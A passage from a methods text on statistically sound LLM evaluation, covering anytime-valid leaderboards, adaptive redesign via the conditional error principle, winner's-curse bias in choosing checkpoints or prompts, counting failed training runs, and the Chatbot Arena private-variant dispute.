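The betting example treats the questions as a random sample. On a leaderboard, every model answers the same fixed set, and scores vary because models sample their answers and AI graders are inconsistent. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this setting, BB-EDGE, in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. They estimate a model's expected mean score on one exact set of questions, with fixed prompts, settings and grading rules. They run the whole benchmark repeatedly and examine the evidence after each full run.

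Betting question by question can fail here. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but one is better at algebra and the other at geometry, and the benchmark puts all the algebra questions first. If the algebra specialist wins 65 of the first 100 questions on which the models differ, its total passes 20 and the team wrongly declares it better. Shuffling the questions would prevent that mistake, but if the benchmark is repeated, a bettor who has learned which questions favour the algebra specialist can still profit by staking more on those, even though the models are equally good overall.

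Real models have such opposite strengths. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Gao and colleagues found that Gemma-4-E4B-it and MiMo-7B-RL differed by only 0.8 points overall, although each did better than the other on some questions. They also tested SERPANT, an item-by-item method designed for a stream of independent comparisons, on ten simulated models. Over 100 repetitions of the benchmark, it made at least one false claim in 0.6% of simulations when no model had particular strengths, 57% when models had different strengths, and 90% when answers to related questions also depended on one another. BB-EDGE made no false claims in 500 simulations of each kind.

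BB-EDGE avoids the problem by tying the stakes to the benchmark's weights. Gao and colleagues first divide the questions into blocks. A question that the model answers in a separate call can be its own block, but two turns of a conversation belong in the same block because the second answer depends on the first. A block containing a share *w* of the questions gets the stake λ*w*/*w*ₘₐₓ, where *w*ₘₐₓ is the largest block's share and 0 ≤ λ < 1. The expected gain from all the bets, before a deduction for unpredictable scores, is proportional to the average difference over the whole benchmark, so strengths on some blocks cancel weaknesses on others. Gao and colleagues prove that no other way of dividing the stakes guarantees this. If one block gets more than its share, the bettor can expect to profit on some pair of equally good models.

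The method also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Ten models form 45 pairs, and either member of a pair might be better, so there are 90 possible claims. Gao and colleagues use a procedure called direct e-Holm, which starts with a cutoff of 20 and, for every claim whose e-value is below 20, adds the difference. If all 45 true claims have strong support and the 45 opposite claims have e-values near zero, the cutoff is about 20 + 45 × 20, or 920. This is 46 times the starting cutoff, but reaching it takes only about 2.3 times as much data because the e-values of true claims grow exponentially. The correction works however strongly the comparisons depend on one another, because an average of e-values is always an e-value.

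On GSM8K, Gao and colleagues' method could rank 41 of the 45 model pairs after two repetitions, while the fastest alternative with the same guarantee needed six. Nine of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs. All the reversals involved three closely matched models, so a single run would have been a poor guide to the close pairs. The method also lets users require a minimum advantage. It showed that Granite-4.1-8B, at 91.4%, was better than Phi-4, at 90.7%, but not by more than one point.

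This speed depends on assuming that, within a run, chance variation on one question is independent of chance variation on another. Gao and colleagues warn that nobody can verify this from the scores alone, and that runs with different random seeds may still share a cache or the state of a provider's system. When they dropped the assumption and treated each run as one block, they could rank only 24 pairs after 100 repetitions, all with gaps above 14 points.

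BB-EDGE also doesn't cover performance on questions outside the benchmark. The team comparing two recipes wants to know how they perform on all questions of a certain kind, but running its 1,000 questions a hundred times would only measure very precisely how they perform on those 1,000.

### Choosing which questions to score

Evaluators can also save money by choosing which questions to ask. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' answers to predict which questions will reveal most about a new one. They report a *confidence sequence*, a range for the model's accuracy that they update after every question and that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the true value at every step. To build it, they run a betting test against each possible accuracy and keep the values whose totals have not reached 1/α, where α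 is 0.05 for a 95% sequence. In their experiments, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their more elaborate rules. One reason is that a rule that rarely picks certain questions has to give them great weight when they do come up, so the bets must be small enough that one unexpected answer cannot wipe out the total.

Zhou and colleagues met the same difficulty in deciding whether a model update has improved accuracy, worsened it or made a negligible difference. An AI judge assesses every answer cheaply, and humans check a selection, commonly the answers about which the judge is unsure. In simulations, that strategy needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, because a rare mistake by a confident judge could wipe out the bettor's total. Zhou and colleagues instead check each answer with a probability at least proportional to how much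 the total could fall if the human label contradicted the judge. They needed fewer labels this way than with any other method they tried. Their procedure uses a threshold of 2/α, or 40, because falsely rejecting either of two null hypotheses can lead to a wrong decision.

Reporting a separate guarantee for each subject area requires scoring more questions. In a simplified case with equally important areas, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) finds that the number of questions needed rises at least in proportion to the number of areas. A team that wants separate intervals for five subjects should therefore expect to score at least five times as many questions as for one overall comparison.

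### Deciding on one update after another

An agent that rewrites its own prompt may have to decide hundreds of times whether to keep a change. ZayxShawn compared PACE with the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score, using 40 test questions and small Qwen2.5 models. When no real improvement was available, the common rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. In an audit on 120 fresh questions, 72% to 100% of those changes showed no benefit, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

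An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well, so most of the benefit came from requiring real evidence rather than from betting. PACE's caution also limited its gains, which averaged 14 points when the agent could have gained about 18 by removing a mildly harmful instruction. Its 5% guarantee applies to each proposed change separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless changes could still accept five.

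A team can limit errors over the whole series by giving each successive decision a smaller share of one error budget, as *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes. For example, the *k*th decision could get 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1), because these shares never add up to more than 5%. The tenth decision would then have a threshold of 2,200 instead of 20, which takes about 2.6 times as much data to reach. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) finds that, for AI systems that analyse studies, the number of simulated studies needed to validate an update also grows slowly, with the logarithm of the update's number.

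Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, divide an error budget over rounds in this way and also reduce the number of scores needed in each round. Their method, BranchCert, compares a batch of candidate programs with the current one on a fixed set of tasks. It takes the tasks in one random order, so those scored so far are always a random sample, and it compares every candidate with the same scores for the current program. Before each round, it uses earlier rounds to predict the results, then bets only on the prediction errors. A bad prediction means the round needs more scores but does not raise the error rate. In six recorded series in which a Qwen model rewrote its own prompt, BranchCert reached a verdict after reading 19.4% of the scores on average, with no wrong verdicts. Assuming the worst about every unread score, which removes all risk of error, required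 reading 39.9%.

Even if every decision is correct, a series of updates can make a model worse. If a team tolerates a loss of one point per update, the model could be ten points worse after ten updates. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) suggests comparing every release with a fixed reference model or limiting the total loss, though its experiments cover only single updates.

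### Planned boundaries or e-values

For a single comparison with a known maximum size, planned boundaries are usually the better choice. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires at most about 3% more questions, while the betting test in the example lowered the chance of detecting a real advantage from 86% to 76%. Hartog and Lei note that e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values when the sample size is fixed.

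E-values are better when nobody knows in advance when the evaluation will end. Suppose a team using the O'Brien–Fleming boundary reaches 1,000 questions with a lead of 2.7 points. It has used its whole error budget, so if it scores another 500 questions and tests again, its false positive rate will exceed 5%. A team with an e-value of 12 at that point can keep multiplying it as new results come in. A second team can also take over with new questions and start from 12, even if it joined because the first team's result was promising. The same flexibility makes e-values useful when a team has to change its design unexpectedly.

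A team that would stop early only to abandon a hopeless recipe needs neither method. It can check results as often as it likes and still use the ordinary threshold for its final test, as in the sample protocol.

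## Changing the design for a reason nobody foresaw

The team comparing two recipes chose the simplest plan, a single test after 1,000 questions. Suppose the team's colleague has scored 500 of them, and the new model leads by 3 points, or 1.5 standard errors. That week, another laboratory reports that recipes of this kind usually add about 2 points. A test on 1,000 questions would detect a 2-point advantage only 29% of the time, so the colleague proposes scoring another 1,500 questions instead of the remaining 500. The protocol has no rule for this, so the change would make the comparison exploratory.

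If someone who had not seen the scores had made the proposal, the team could have tested all 2,000 questions at the usual threshold. *Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kunz, Jörgens and colleagues, 2020) advises trial teams to consider such blinded changes first, because they carry less risk of false positives. But the colleague knows the new model is ahead, and might not have suggested more questions if it had been behind.

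The team can still make the change safely by using the *conditional error principle*. Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger introduced the underlying idea in 1995. In *A general statistical principle for changing a design any time* (2004), Müller and Schäfer extended it to let researchers redesign the rest of a study at any point, even if they planned no interim analysis.

### Calculating the conditional error

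The *conditional error* is the probability, given the data so far and no true effect, that the original test would reject the null hypothesis. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the statistics from the two halves of the 1,000 questions, the final statistic is (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2. The team would call the new model better if the final statistic exceeded 1.96. With Z₁ at 1.5, Z₂ would have to exceed 1.96√2 − 1.5, or about 1.27. If the models are equally good, that happens about 10% of the time, so the conditional error is about 0.10.

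The team can now replace the second half with any new test of the same hypothesis on new questions, as long as that test has at most a 10% chance of a false positive. With 1,500 new questions, the new model must lead by about 1.5 points to succeed. If its true advantage is 2 points, it will succeed 68% of the time, compared with 39% with the original 500 questions.

| Lead after 500 questions | Statistic | Level for the second stage | Lead needed on 1,500 new questions |
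|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0.3% | 3.2 points |
| 1 point | 0.5 | 1.2% | 2.6 points |
| 2 points | 1.0 | 3.8% | 2.0 points |
| 3 points | 1.5 | 10% | 1.5 points |
| 4 points | 2.0 | 22% | 0.9 points |
| 6 points | 3.0 | 59% | −0.3 points |

After a tie, the second-stage result has to meet a very strict standard. Ignoring the first 500 questions and starting again at 2.5% would give the new model a second chance to pass. After a 6-point lead, the new model can pass even if it is slightly behind on the new questions.

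### Why the error rate stays the same

Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, give a proof that takes one line. Let D be the data so far and A(D) the conditional error. If there is no true effect, then

P(new test rejects) = E[P(new test rejects | D)] ≤ E[A(D)] = P(original test rejects) ≤ α.

The inequality in the middle holds because the team chose a new test whose false positive rate, given D, is at most A(D). The next step holds because averaging the conditional error over all the data the first half might have produced gives the original test's overall false positive rate. So the new procedure produces false positives no more often than the original would have.

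The proof does not depend on why the team changed the design, or on what it would have done with different data. A team could extend its test simply because it disliked the halfway result, and the error rate would still be at most 2.5%. If the team changes nothing, it runs the original test, so the option to change has no effect unless the team uses it.

The team has to change the design before the original test ends. If the new model leads by 2.7 points after 900 questions, the conditional error is about 22%. If it has the same lead after all 1,000, the original test has failed and the conditional error is zero, so extending the test can't change the result.

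The new stage may include several looks at the data, provided that their combined error stays within the limit. Kunz and colleagues suggest this for trials that had to stop recruiting in 2020 and whose organisers wanted to analyse the data they had before deciding whether to resume. They note that adding a look will generally reduce a trial's power. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also warned that the pandemic should not automatically encourage unplanned analyses.

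Some trial protocols mention the principle. *Early versus late initiation of renal replacement therapy in critically ill patients*, the protocol of a kidney trial called ELAIN, allowed the investigators to use the principle to change the number and schedule of later analyses, but only by written amendment and with the study committee's agreement.

Researchers have also extended the principle to trials with several arms. Suppose the team had tested two new recipes against the baseline, each at 1.25%, and both were 3 points ahead halfway. Each would have a conditional error of about 4.7%. If the team dropped one recipe because it was too expensive to run, they could add the two conditional errors and test the other at 9.5%. *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multiarm, Multiple Endpoint, Two‐Stage Designs* uses such sums when researchers drop hypotheses or change sample sizes. *Adding experimental treatment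 arms to Multi-Arm Multi-Stage platform trials in progress* (Burnett, König and Jaki, 2020) uses conditional errors to let new treatments join a trial in progress.

### Preparing for a change with a combination test

To calculate a conditional error, the team has to know how the original test would have behaved on data it will never collect. In the example, that depends on how often the models would have disagreed on the 500 unscored questions. A wrong guess makes little difference here. If they had disagreed on 30% of those questions instead of 20%, the conditional error would be 9.6% instead of 10.2%. But *Conditional Power and Friends* (2020) warns that the principle can be difficult to extend to tests that depend on such unknown quantities, and suggests the alternative of fixing in advance a rule for combining the stages.

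A *combination test* does this. The team calculates a separate p-value from each stage's data and combines them with a rule it chose before the study began. Fisher's product test multiplies the p-values and, for an error rate of 2.5%, rejects the null hypothesis if the product is at most 0.0038. The inverse normal method converts each p-value back into a standard normal statistic and adds the two with fixed weights. With equal weights, it rejects if Z₁ + Z₂ exceeds 2.77, as the team's original test did.

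The choice of rule affects how much a poor first half counts against the new model. If the first-half statistic is 1.5 (a p-value of 0.067), Fisher's test sets the significance level for the second half at 0.0038/0.067, or 5.7%, while the inverse normal method sets it at 10%. After a tie, the levels are 0.8% under Fisher's test and 0.3% under the inverse normal method. Fisher's test also lets the team stop and declare a winner if the first p-value is below 0.0038.

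With either rule, the team must fix the design of the first stage in advance but can leave the size of the second stage undecided. It can also add more stages by treating the second p-value as the result of another combination test, and so on. To keep these options open, the protocol needs only a sentence naming the rule. That sentence would also meet ICH's requirement that the designers of an adaptive trial specify beforehand how they will combine evidence across stages.

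### The same test in the language of betting

Statisticians developed adaptive designs and e-values separately, but Brannath and Fischer show that the two are formally equivalent. To translate a two-stage design into e-values, let ψ be 1 if the second-stage test rejects the null hypothesis and 0 if it does not. The two e-values are then

E₁ = A/α and E₂ = ψ/A.

In the example, E₁ is 0.102/0.025, or about 4.1. If the second stage succeeds, E₂ is about 9.8 and the product is 40, which is 1/α. If it fails, the product is zero. In betting terms, the gambler has turned 1 into 4.1 and now stakes all of it on a final bet, which will either raise the total to 40 or reduce it to zero.

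The translation also works in reverse and for any number of stages. A running total M corresponds to a conditional error of αM, capped at 1. In a test at the 5% level, a team whose total has reached 12 has a conditional error of 60%. If the team is about to run out of money, it can finish with an ordinary test on new questions at the 60% level, which is far easier than reaching a total of 20. But if it fails that test, its total falls to zero, leaving it no evidence to build on.

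Brannath and Fischer find that adaptive designs and e-values differ mainly in emphasis. Adaptive designs are designed to use the whole permitted error rate, which gives them more power. E-values sacrifice some of that power so that anyone can continue the test later. They also let researchers choose the significance level after seeing the results, though the guarantee then limits the average loss from false positives instead of their frequency at a fixed level. A drug regulator could use this to demand stronger evidence of benefit for a treatment that turned out to have more side effects.

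Brannath and Fischer prove that this freedom to choose the level necessarily makes a test stricter than it needs to be. When researchers know how the e-values behave under the null hypothesis, they can often convert the test into a combination test that rejects the null hypothesis whenever the original would, and in some other cases too. Conditional errors are also easier to use for planning, because they give the next stage's level, which a team needs to work out how many questions to score.

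### What the team cannot change

All these guarantees apply to the hypothesis the team originally tested. The team can add questions of the same kind, sample several answers to each and average the scores, or use a more sensitive test. But it has to keep comparing the same two checkpoints, because further training would produce a different model.

The team also has to keep the same measure of success. Müller and Schäfer say researchers can change the outcome measure, but the error guarantee then holds only when there is no difference on either measure. Suppose the two models are equally good according to the old grader, but a new grader favours the new model by 5 points. If the team uses the old grader for the first 500 questions and the new grader for the other 500, it will declare the new model better 42% of the time. It could truthfully say that the models differ according to at least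 one grader, but not that the new model is better by the original standard. For the same reason, a team that changes its reward midway cannot use the new reward as the measure of success in the second stage.

The patient population changed during CAPE-Cod, a French trial of hydrocortisone for severe pneumonia. Its entry rules did not exclude patients with COVID-19, so hospitals began to enrol them. Kunz and colleagues report that the organisers paused the original trial and set up a separate study for the COVID-19 patients, with its own stopping boundaries. An AI team should do the same if it becomes interested in a new kind of question halfway through.

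START:REACTS, a British trial of shoulder surgery, changed its main outcome. Many patients were unwilling to go to hospital for the original assessment, so the team switched to a questionnaire that patients could complete by post or phone. According to Kunz and colleagues, this did not harm the trial's integrity, because the team made the change before seeing any interim data and had been collecting the questionnaire from the start. The team did not need to use the conditional error for this change, although the trial now answers a slightly different question.

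A team must also keep the first-stage data out of the second-stage test, because the conditional error level already takes them into account. If the team always ran all 1,000 questions as planned but tested them together at that level, its overall false positive rate would be 6.7% instead of 2.5%. Asking the models the first 500 questions again would not count as new data.

Finally, the principle requires the original test to be in writing, because the conditional error depends on how many questions the team planned to score, and nobody can check an unrecorded plan. Suppose a team has scored 500 questions with no recorded plan, and the new model leads by 3.8 points. The conditional error is 19% if the team says it had intended to score 1,000 questions, and 31% if it says it had intended to stop at 550.

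### Unequal weights and the risk of abuse

Critics object that such methods weight observations unequally. In the example, each of the first 500 questions counts about 1.7 times as much as each of the 1,500 added later. Suppose the new model leads by 3 points on the early questions and 1.5 on the later ones. It passes the redesigned test, but its lead over all 2,000 questions is 1.9 points, just short of the 1.96 that an ordinary test would require. Bowden and Mander (2014), in *A review and re-interpretation of a group-sequential approach*, note that critics consider unequal weights inefficient. They also expect most doctors would trust the standard analysis if the two conflicted.

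They favour a method that gives every patient equal weight and sets the final threshold before the trial begins. But that method needs a formula, chosen in advance, for setting the new sample size from the interim result, so it can't be used for an unforeseen change. Unequal weights also lose little power here. If the true advantage is 2 points and the team always scores 2,000 questions, the weighted test detects it 49% of the time, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned at that size. A team worried about conflicting results can require the new model to pass both tests, which can only reduce false positives.

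The risk of abuse is a stronger objection. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) says that adaptation "is not improvisation", and that regulators, clinicians and patients should be able to inspect the possible changes before a trial starts. EMA (2007) warned of "problems and pitfalls" in making a confirmatory trial flexible in any way. ICH's draft does not cover unplanned changes, even those that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected results, so a company that made such a change could not cite the draft to support it.

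The conditional error principle removes one incentive for abuse, because no redesign can raise the false positive rate if the team follows the rules. The team could still break them by scoring the 1,500 new questions and also checking whether the first 500 would have passed the original test, which gives the new model two chances. The colleague should therefore record the halfway statistic, the conditional error and the new test before scoring anything else. The engineers should not see that record until the end, because it would reveal the new model's lead.

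## Dropping and choosing checkpoints, runs and variants

So far the team has compared two models that it named in advance. Many teams start with more candidates than they report. They stop training a recipe that is losing, publish the highest-scoring of several checkpoints, or leave out runs that failed. Dropping a losing recipe doesn't necessarily raise the false positive rate. Publishing the highest score overstates performance on average, and leaving out failed runs means the average describes only the runs that succeeded.

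### How far the best score overstates the truth

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the team tests each on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3/500). A single score is about as likely to be too low as too high, but the largest of ten independent errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. The best score will be about 73.2% on average, 3.2 points above the true accuracy.

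Checkpoints from one run usually get many of the same questions right, so the errors in their scores are not independent. If the test happens to contain easy questions, all ten scores rise together without changing which checkpoint comes first. Only the part of the error specific to each checkpoint produces the winner's curse. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, that part makes up a quarter of the variance, so its standard deviation is half that of the total error, and the average overstatement falls to 1.6 points.

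| Equally good checkpoints | Overstatement if errors are independent | If their correlation is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |

An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives little protection against the bias from picking the best score. If ten independent scores all estimate a true value of 70%, the interval around the best one lies entirely above 70% about 22% of the time.

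*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated choosing the best-scoring of several equally good prompts, rather than checkpoints, on tests of 500 questions. The best score was too high by 3.1 points with ten prompts and 4.0 with fifty. When one system had fifty prompts and an equally good rival had three, the system with fifty had the higher best score 94% of the time.

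Real searches produce errors of a similar size. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn had a program try 250 configurations of conventional machine-learning methods on each dataset and choose between them using at most about 500 examples. On 29 two-class datasets, the chosen configuration's accuracy fell by an average of 3.3 points on unseen data (median 2.3). Some of that drop arose because the program used earlier scores to decide what to try next, a problem that grows over many rounds of feedback.

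Choosing by score is still worthwhile when the candidates differ. Suppose the ten checkpoints' true accuracies vary as much as the measurement errors do, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The top scorer will then appear 4.5 points better than a typical checkpoint but really be only 2.2 points better. The team should still choose it, but should not publish its score, because that score overstates its accuracy.

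### Dropping arms that are losing

Suppose the team had trained five new recipes alongside the standard one, and any two of the six models disagree on a fifth of the questions. A new model passes if it beats the baseline by more than 1.96 standard errors. If all six models are equally good, at least one new model will pass about 9% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the team had trained only one new recipe.

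The team could divide the 2.5% by five, which gives a threshold of 2.58. Charles Dunnett's 1955 test, designed for comparisons that share a control group, gives a slightly lower threshold of 2.51. It accounts for the correlation that the shared baseline creates between the five comparisons, which is 0.5 here. With Dunnett's threshold, a new model needs a lead of about 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 if it had been the only new model.

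Halfway through the 1,000 questions, the team drops the four new models with the lowest scores and finishes testing the leader. If it keeps the threshold for five models, its false positive rate is about 1.9%, which is lower than if it had dropped none. Any survivor that passes would also have passed if the other four had continued, so dropping them can only remove false positives. If the team instead returns to 1.96 because only one comparison is left, the rate is about 7%. The team may drop a model because of its score, its cost or a hunch, provided that the correction counts every model that started.

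The team needs no correction if it picks its finalist on separate questions. In the sample protocol, it could choose among the five using the 300 monitoring questions, then test the finalist once on the 1,000 final questions.

Multi-arm multi-stage trials combine Dunnett's approach with repeated looks at the data. Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues (2024), in *A Preplanned Multi‐Stage Platform Trial for Discovering Multiple Superior Treatments*, describe a version that also lets new arms join at planned points. To set the boundaries for success and for dropping an arm, they consider every combination of stages at which all the arms could stop without success. The family-wise error rate is one minus the total probability of these outcomes when no treatment works. The calculation still includes arms that stop at the first analysis.

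This protection can increase the number of patients a trial needs. Greenstreet and colleagues find that a platform trial that has to control the family-wise error rate may in many scenarios need as many patients as separate trials would.

Dunnett's threshold does not correct the bias in the survivor's estimated lead. If all five new models are as good as the baseline, the one that scores highest on the first 500 questions will beat the baseline by 1.6 points on average. Its average lead on the next 500 is zero, so its lead over all 1,000 is on average 0.8 points too large. The team can remove the bias by estimating the lead from only the second 500 questions, but this raises the standard error from 1.4 to 2 points.

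### Leaving out failed runs

To make a claim about the recipes rather than two particular models, the team needs several training runs of each recipe. Suppose it trains each recipe with ten random seeds. All ten standard runs finish and average 60% accuracy. Seven runs of the new recipe finish and average 63%, but the other three diverge, meaning their loss shoots up, and the resulting models answer 5% of the questions correctly. The new recipe is 3 points better if the team leaves out the diverged runs as broken, but if it counts them, the new recipe averages 45.6%, about 14 points worse than the standard one.

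Less dramatic exclusions also distort the result. Suppose the scores of ten runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the team finds a reason to exclude the three lowest-scoring runs as failures. The average of the other seven will be about 0.9 points too high.

Clinical trials have the same problem with patients who stop taking a drug. Some stop because it makes them ill or does nothing for them, so removing them from the analysis makes the drug look better. The *intention-to-treat* rule requires analysts to compare all patients in their assigned groups, whether or not they completed the treatment. Under this rule, the headline result of the trial of AI help in a biology laboratory could not be based only on the people who attended nearly every session.

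The equivalent rule for training is to count every run that starts. A diverged run gets the score of its final checkpoint, however bad, or a penalty the team set beforehand. The average then describes what someone who uses the recipe once can expect.

Most developers would restart a diverged run, so they may care more about the average among finished models. The team can legitimately report that average if it specifies it in advance and reports the failures too. With seven of ten runs finishing, the new recipe needs about 1.4 starts per finished model, so a fair comparison would give the standard recipe a similar computing budget. The team should also define failure by something other than the test score, such as the rise in loss that triggers a restart in the sample protocol.

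If a power cut unrelated to the recipe stops a run, the team can continue the run from its last checkpoint, or replace it, without favouring either side. But the team should be wary of calling a crash a hardware fault if the new recipe uses more memory and crashes more often. It should also avoid concluding too much from a few failures. If the two recipes were equally unstable and three of the 20 runs failed, all three would belong to the new recipe about 11% of the time.

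### Getting a fair score for the chosen checkpoint

The simplest way to avoid the winner's curse is to fix the choice in advance, for example by always reporting the last checkpoint. The team can then use all its questions to measure one model, but it gives up the chance to pick a better one. Alternatively, it could use some questions to choose a model and report that model's score on others, or keep the best score and widen the interval around it.

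The next table compares these options for ten checkpoints whose errors are independent and whose true accuracies again vary by about 2 points. The gain is how much higher the reported checkpoint's true accuracy is than a typical checkpoint's.

| Method | Average gain from choosing | Average overstatement | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on 500 questions | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | ±4.0 points, too narrow |
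| Last checkpoint, chosen in advance | None | None | ±4.0 points |
| Choose on 250 questions, report on the other 250 | 1.8 points | None | ±5.7 points |
| Choose on 500 questions, report on 500 new ones | 2.2 points | None | ±4.0 points |
| Best score with an interval that allows for ten choices | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | ±5.8 points |

New questions give the best result, and only the chosen checkpoint has to answer them, which adds 500 answers to the 5,000 the team has already collected. The harder part is writing good questions and keeping them unseen. If no more are available, the team can split the existing set, but this makes the accuracy estimate somewhat less precise and the choice of checkpoint less reliable. The wide interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time whichever checkpoint is chosen, but its centre is still too high.

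The figures underestimate the last checkpoint because they are based on the assumption that it is no better than the others. In a run that is still improving, it will often be among the best.

### Repeated splits: the SIREN method

The result of a single split also depends on luck, because a different division of the questions might have favoured another checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, reduces this problem by averaging over many splits. They designed it for teams that use a program to search for a good prompt, but it applies to any fixed list of candidates.

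In SIREN, the team freezes a shortlist of prompts once the search has ended and takes a pool of questions that the search did not use. It divides the pool at random into two halves and scores every prompt on the first. It then gives the prompts weights that add up to 1, with prompt *k*'s weight proportional to exp(*s*ₖ/τ), where *s*ₖ is its score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring prompts. Next, it scores the prompts on the second half and takes the weighted average of those scores, so a prompt that was lucky on the first half has no advantage on the second. The team repeats this with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.

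To calculate the interval, the team first works out how much each question contributed to the final figure. A question contributes directly when it is in the second half of a split, and indirectly, by shifting the weights, when it is in the first. The team multiplies the contributions by random numbers, adds them up, and repeats this 2,000 times to see how much the total varies. This method, called a multiplier bootstrap, is quick because it doesn't require rerunning the search or the splits.

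The result estimates how well the model would do on new questions if the team picked a prompt from the shortlist at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. In the main experiments, τ was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1, so a prompt that scored 40% got only about 10% more weight than one that scored 30%. The quantity being estimated was therefore close to the shortlist's average performance. A team that will deploy only its best prompt would want an estimate for that prompt instead.

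The guarantee also requires that the questions are a random sample that played no part in the search, the random splits don't depend on the scores, the pool is large compared with the shortlist, and the weights change smoothly with the scores. If the team instead picks a single winner in each split, a tiny change in scores can switch the winner, and the bootstrap misses this source of variation. In simulations with two prompts of similar quality, 95% intervals based on single winners contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for the smooth weights. Even when all the conditions hold, the interval applies only to this shortlist, and another run of the search might have produced a better or worse one.

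Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The two subjects, 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets made 176 combinations. The table shows how far each reported score was, on average, from a reference value for the weighted shortlist.

| Subject and search method | Best score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
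| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | −0.01 points |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 points | −0.05 points |
| Law, random search | +1.90 points | +0.08 points |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 points | −0.20 points |

The choice of method often affected whether tuning seemed to help. SIREN matched the reference on whether the tuned system beat the default prompt in 167 of the 176 combinations, and the best score matched it in 109. For the model Yi-1.5 on mathematics, with DSPy and a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the default prompt scored 19.6%. The best tuned prompt scored 21.4%, but SIREN and the reference both gave 19.3% for the tuned system.

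These results make SIREN look better than it is, because the reference was the same weighted average over 100,000 splits of the same scores. They mainly show that ten splits are enough. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. But that comparison treated the observed scores as the truth, so it could not detect a prompt that had scored well on the whole pool by luck.

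The simulations are better evidence, because the true accuracy is known. With fifty equally good prompts and 500 questions, an ordinary 95% interval around the best score contained the true accuracy 49% of the time, while SIREN's interval contained it 94% of the time. SIREN is therefore a good way to report how well a search procedure typically performs. For a single prompt that a team has decided to deploy, a test on new questions is simpler and measures that prompt's accuracy directly.

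### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Selection is harder to correct when outsiders do not know how many candidates there were. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses against the others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

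*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some providers had tested many private variants and did not have to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The paper's conference version reports that Meta then made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a provider could gain by publishing only its best variant. They report a gain of about 100 rating points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Both figures depend on how much the variants truly differ, which the researchers had to assume.

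They also tried it on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, and the two entries received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the two ratings of the identical model had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but a provider that can publish the higher of two noisy ratings still benefits from the noise. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a provider tested 27 identical models and their ratings were that noisy, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

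Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it would disappear as new votes came in. It also objected that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of variance, and that helping providers find their best model is good. The two sides were partly measuring different things, because the simulation includes real differences between variants as well as luck. A provider that picks a better variant has earned the higher rating. New votes remove only the part due to luck. If the old votes still count, this happens gradually, and an 11-point error would shrink to about 5.5 after another 3,000 votes.

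A high rating can also belong to a model that the developer does not release to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the public version separately.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. If a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena instead planned to mark the model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

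Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, goes further in one respect, because any model tested anonymously before its release now has a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes, however many variants the provider tried. A provider that lists a model before its public release must also confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical. Providers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Readers can therefore wait for a score based on new votes, but they still cannot tell how many variants a provider tried.

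## Using the same test set for many rounds of decisions

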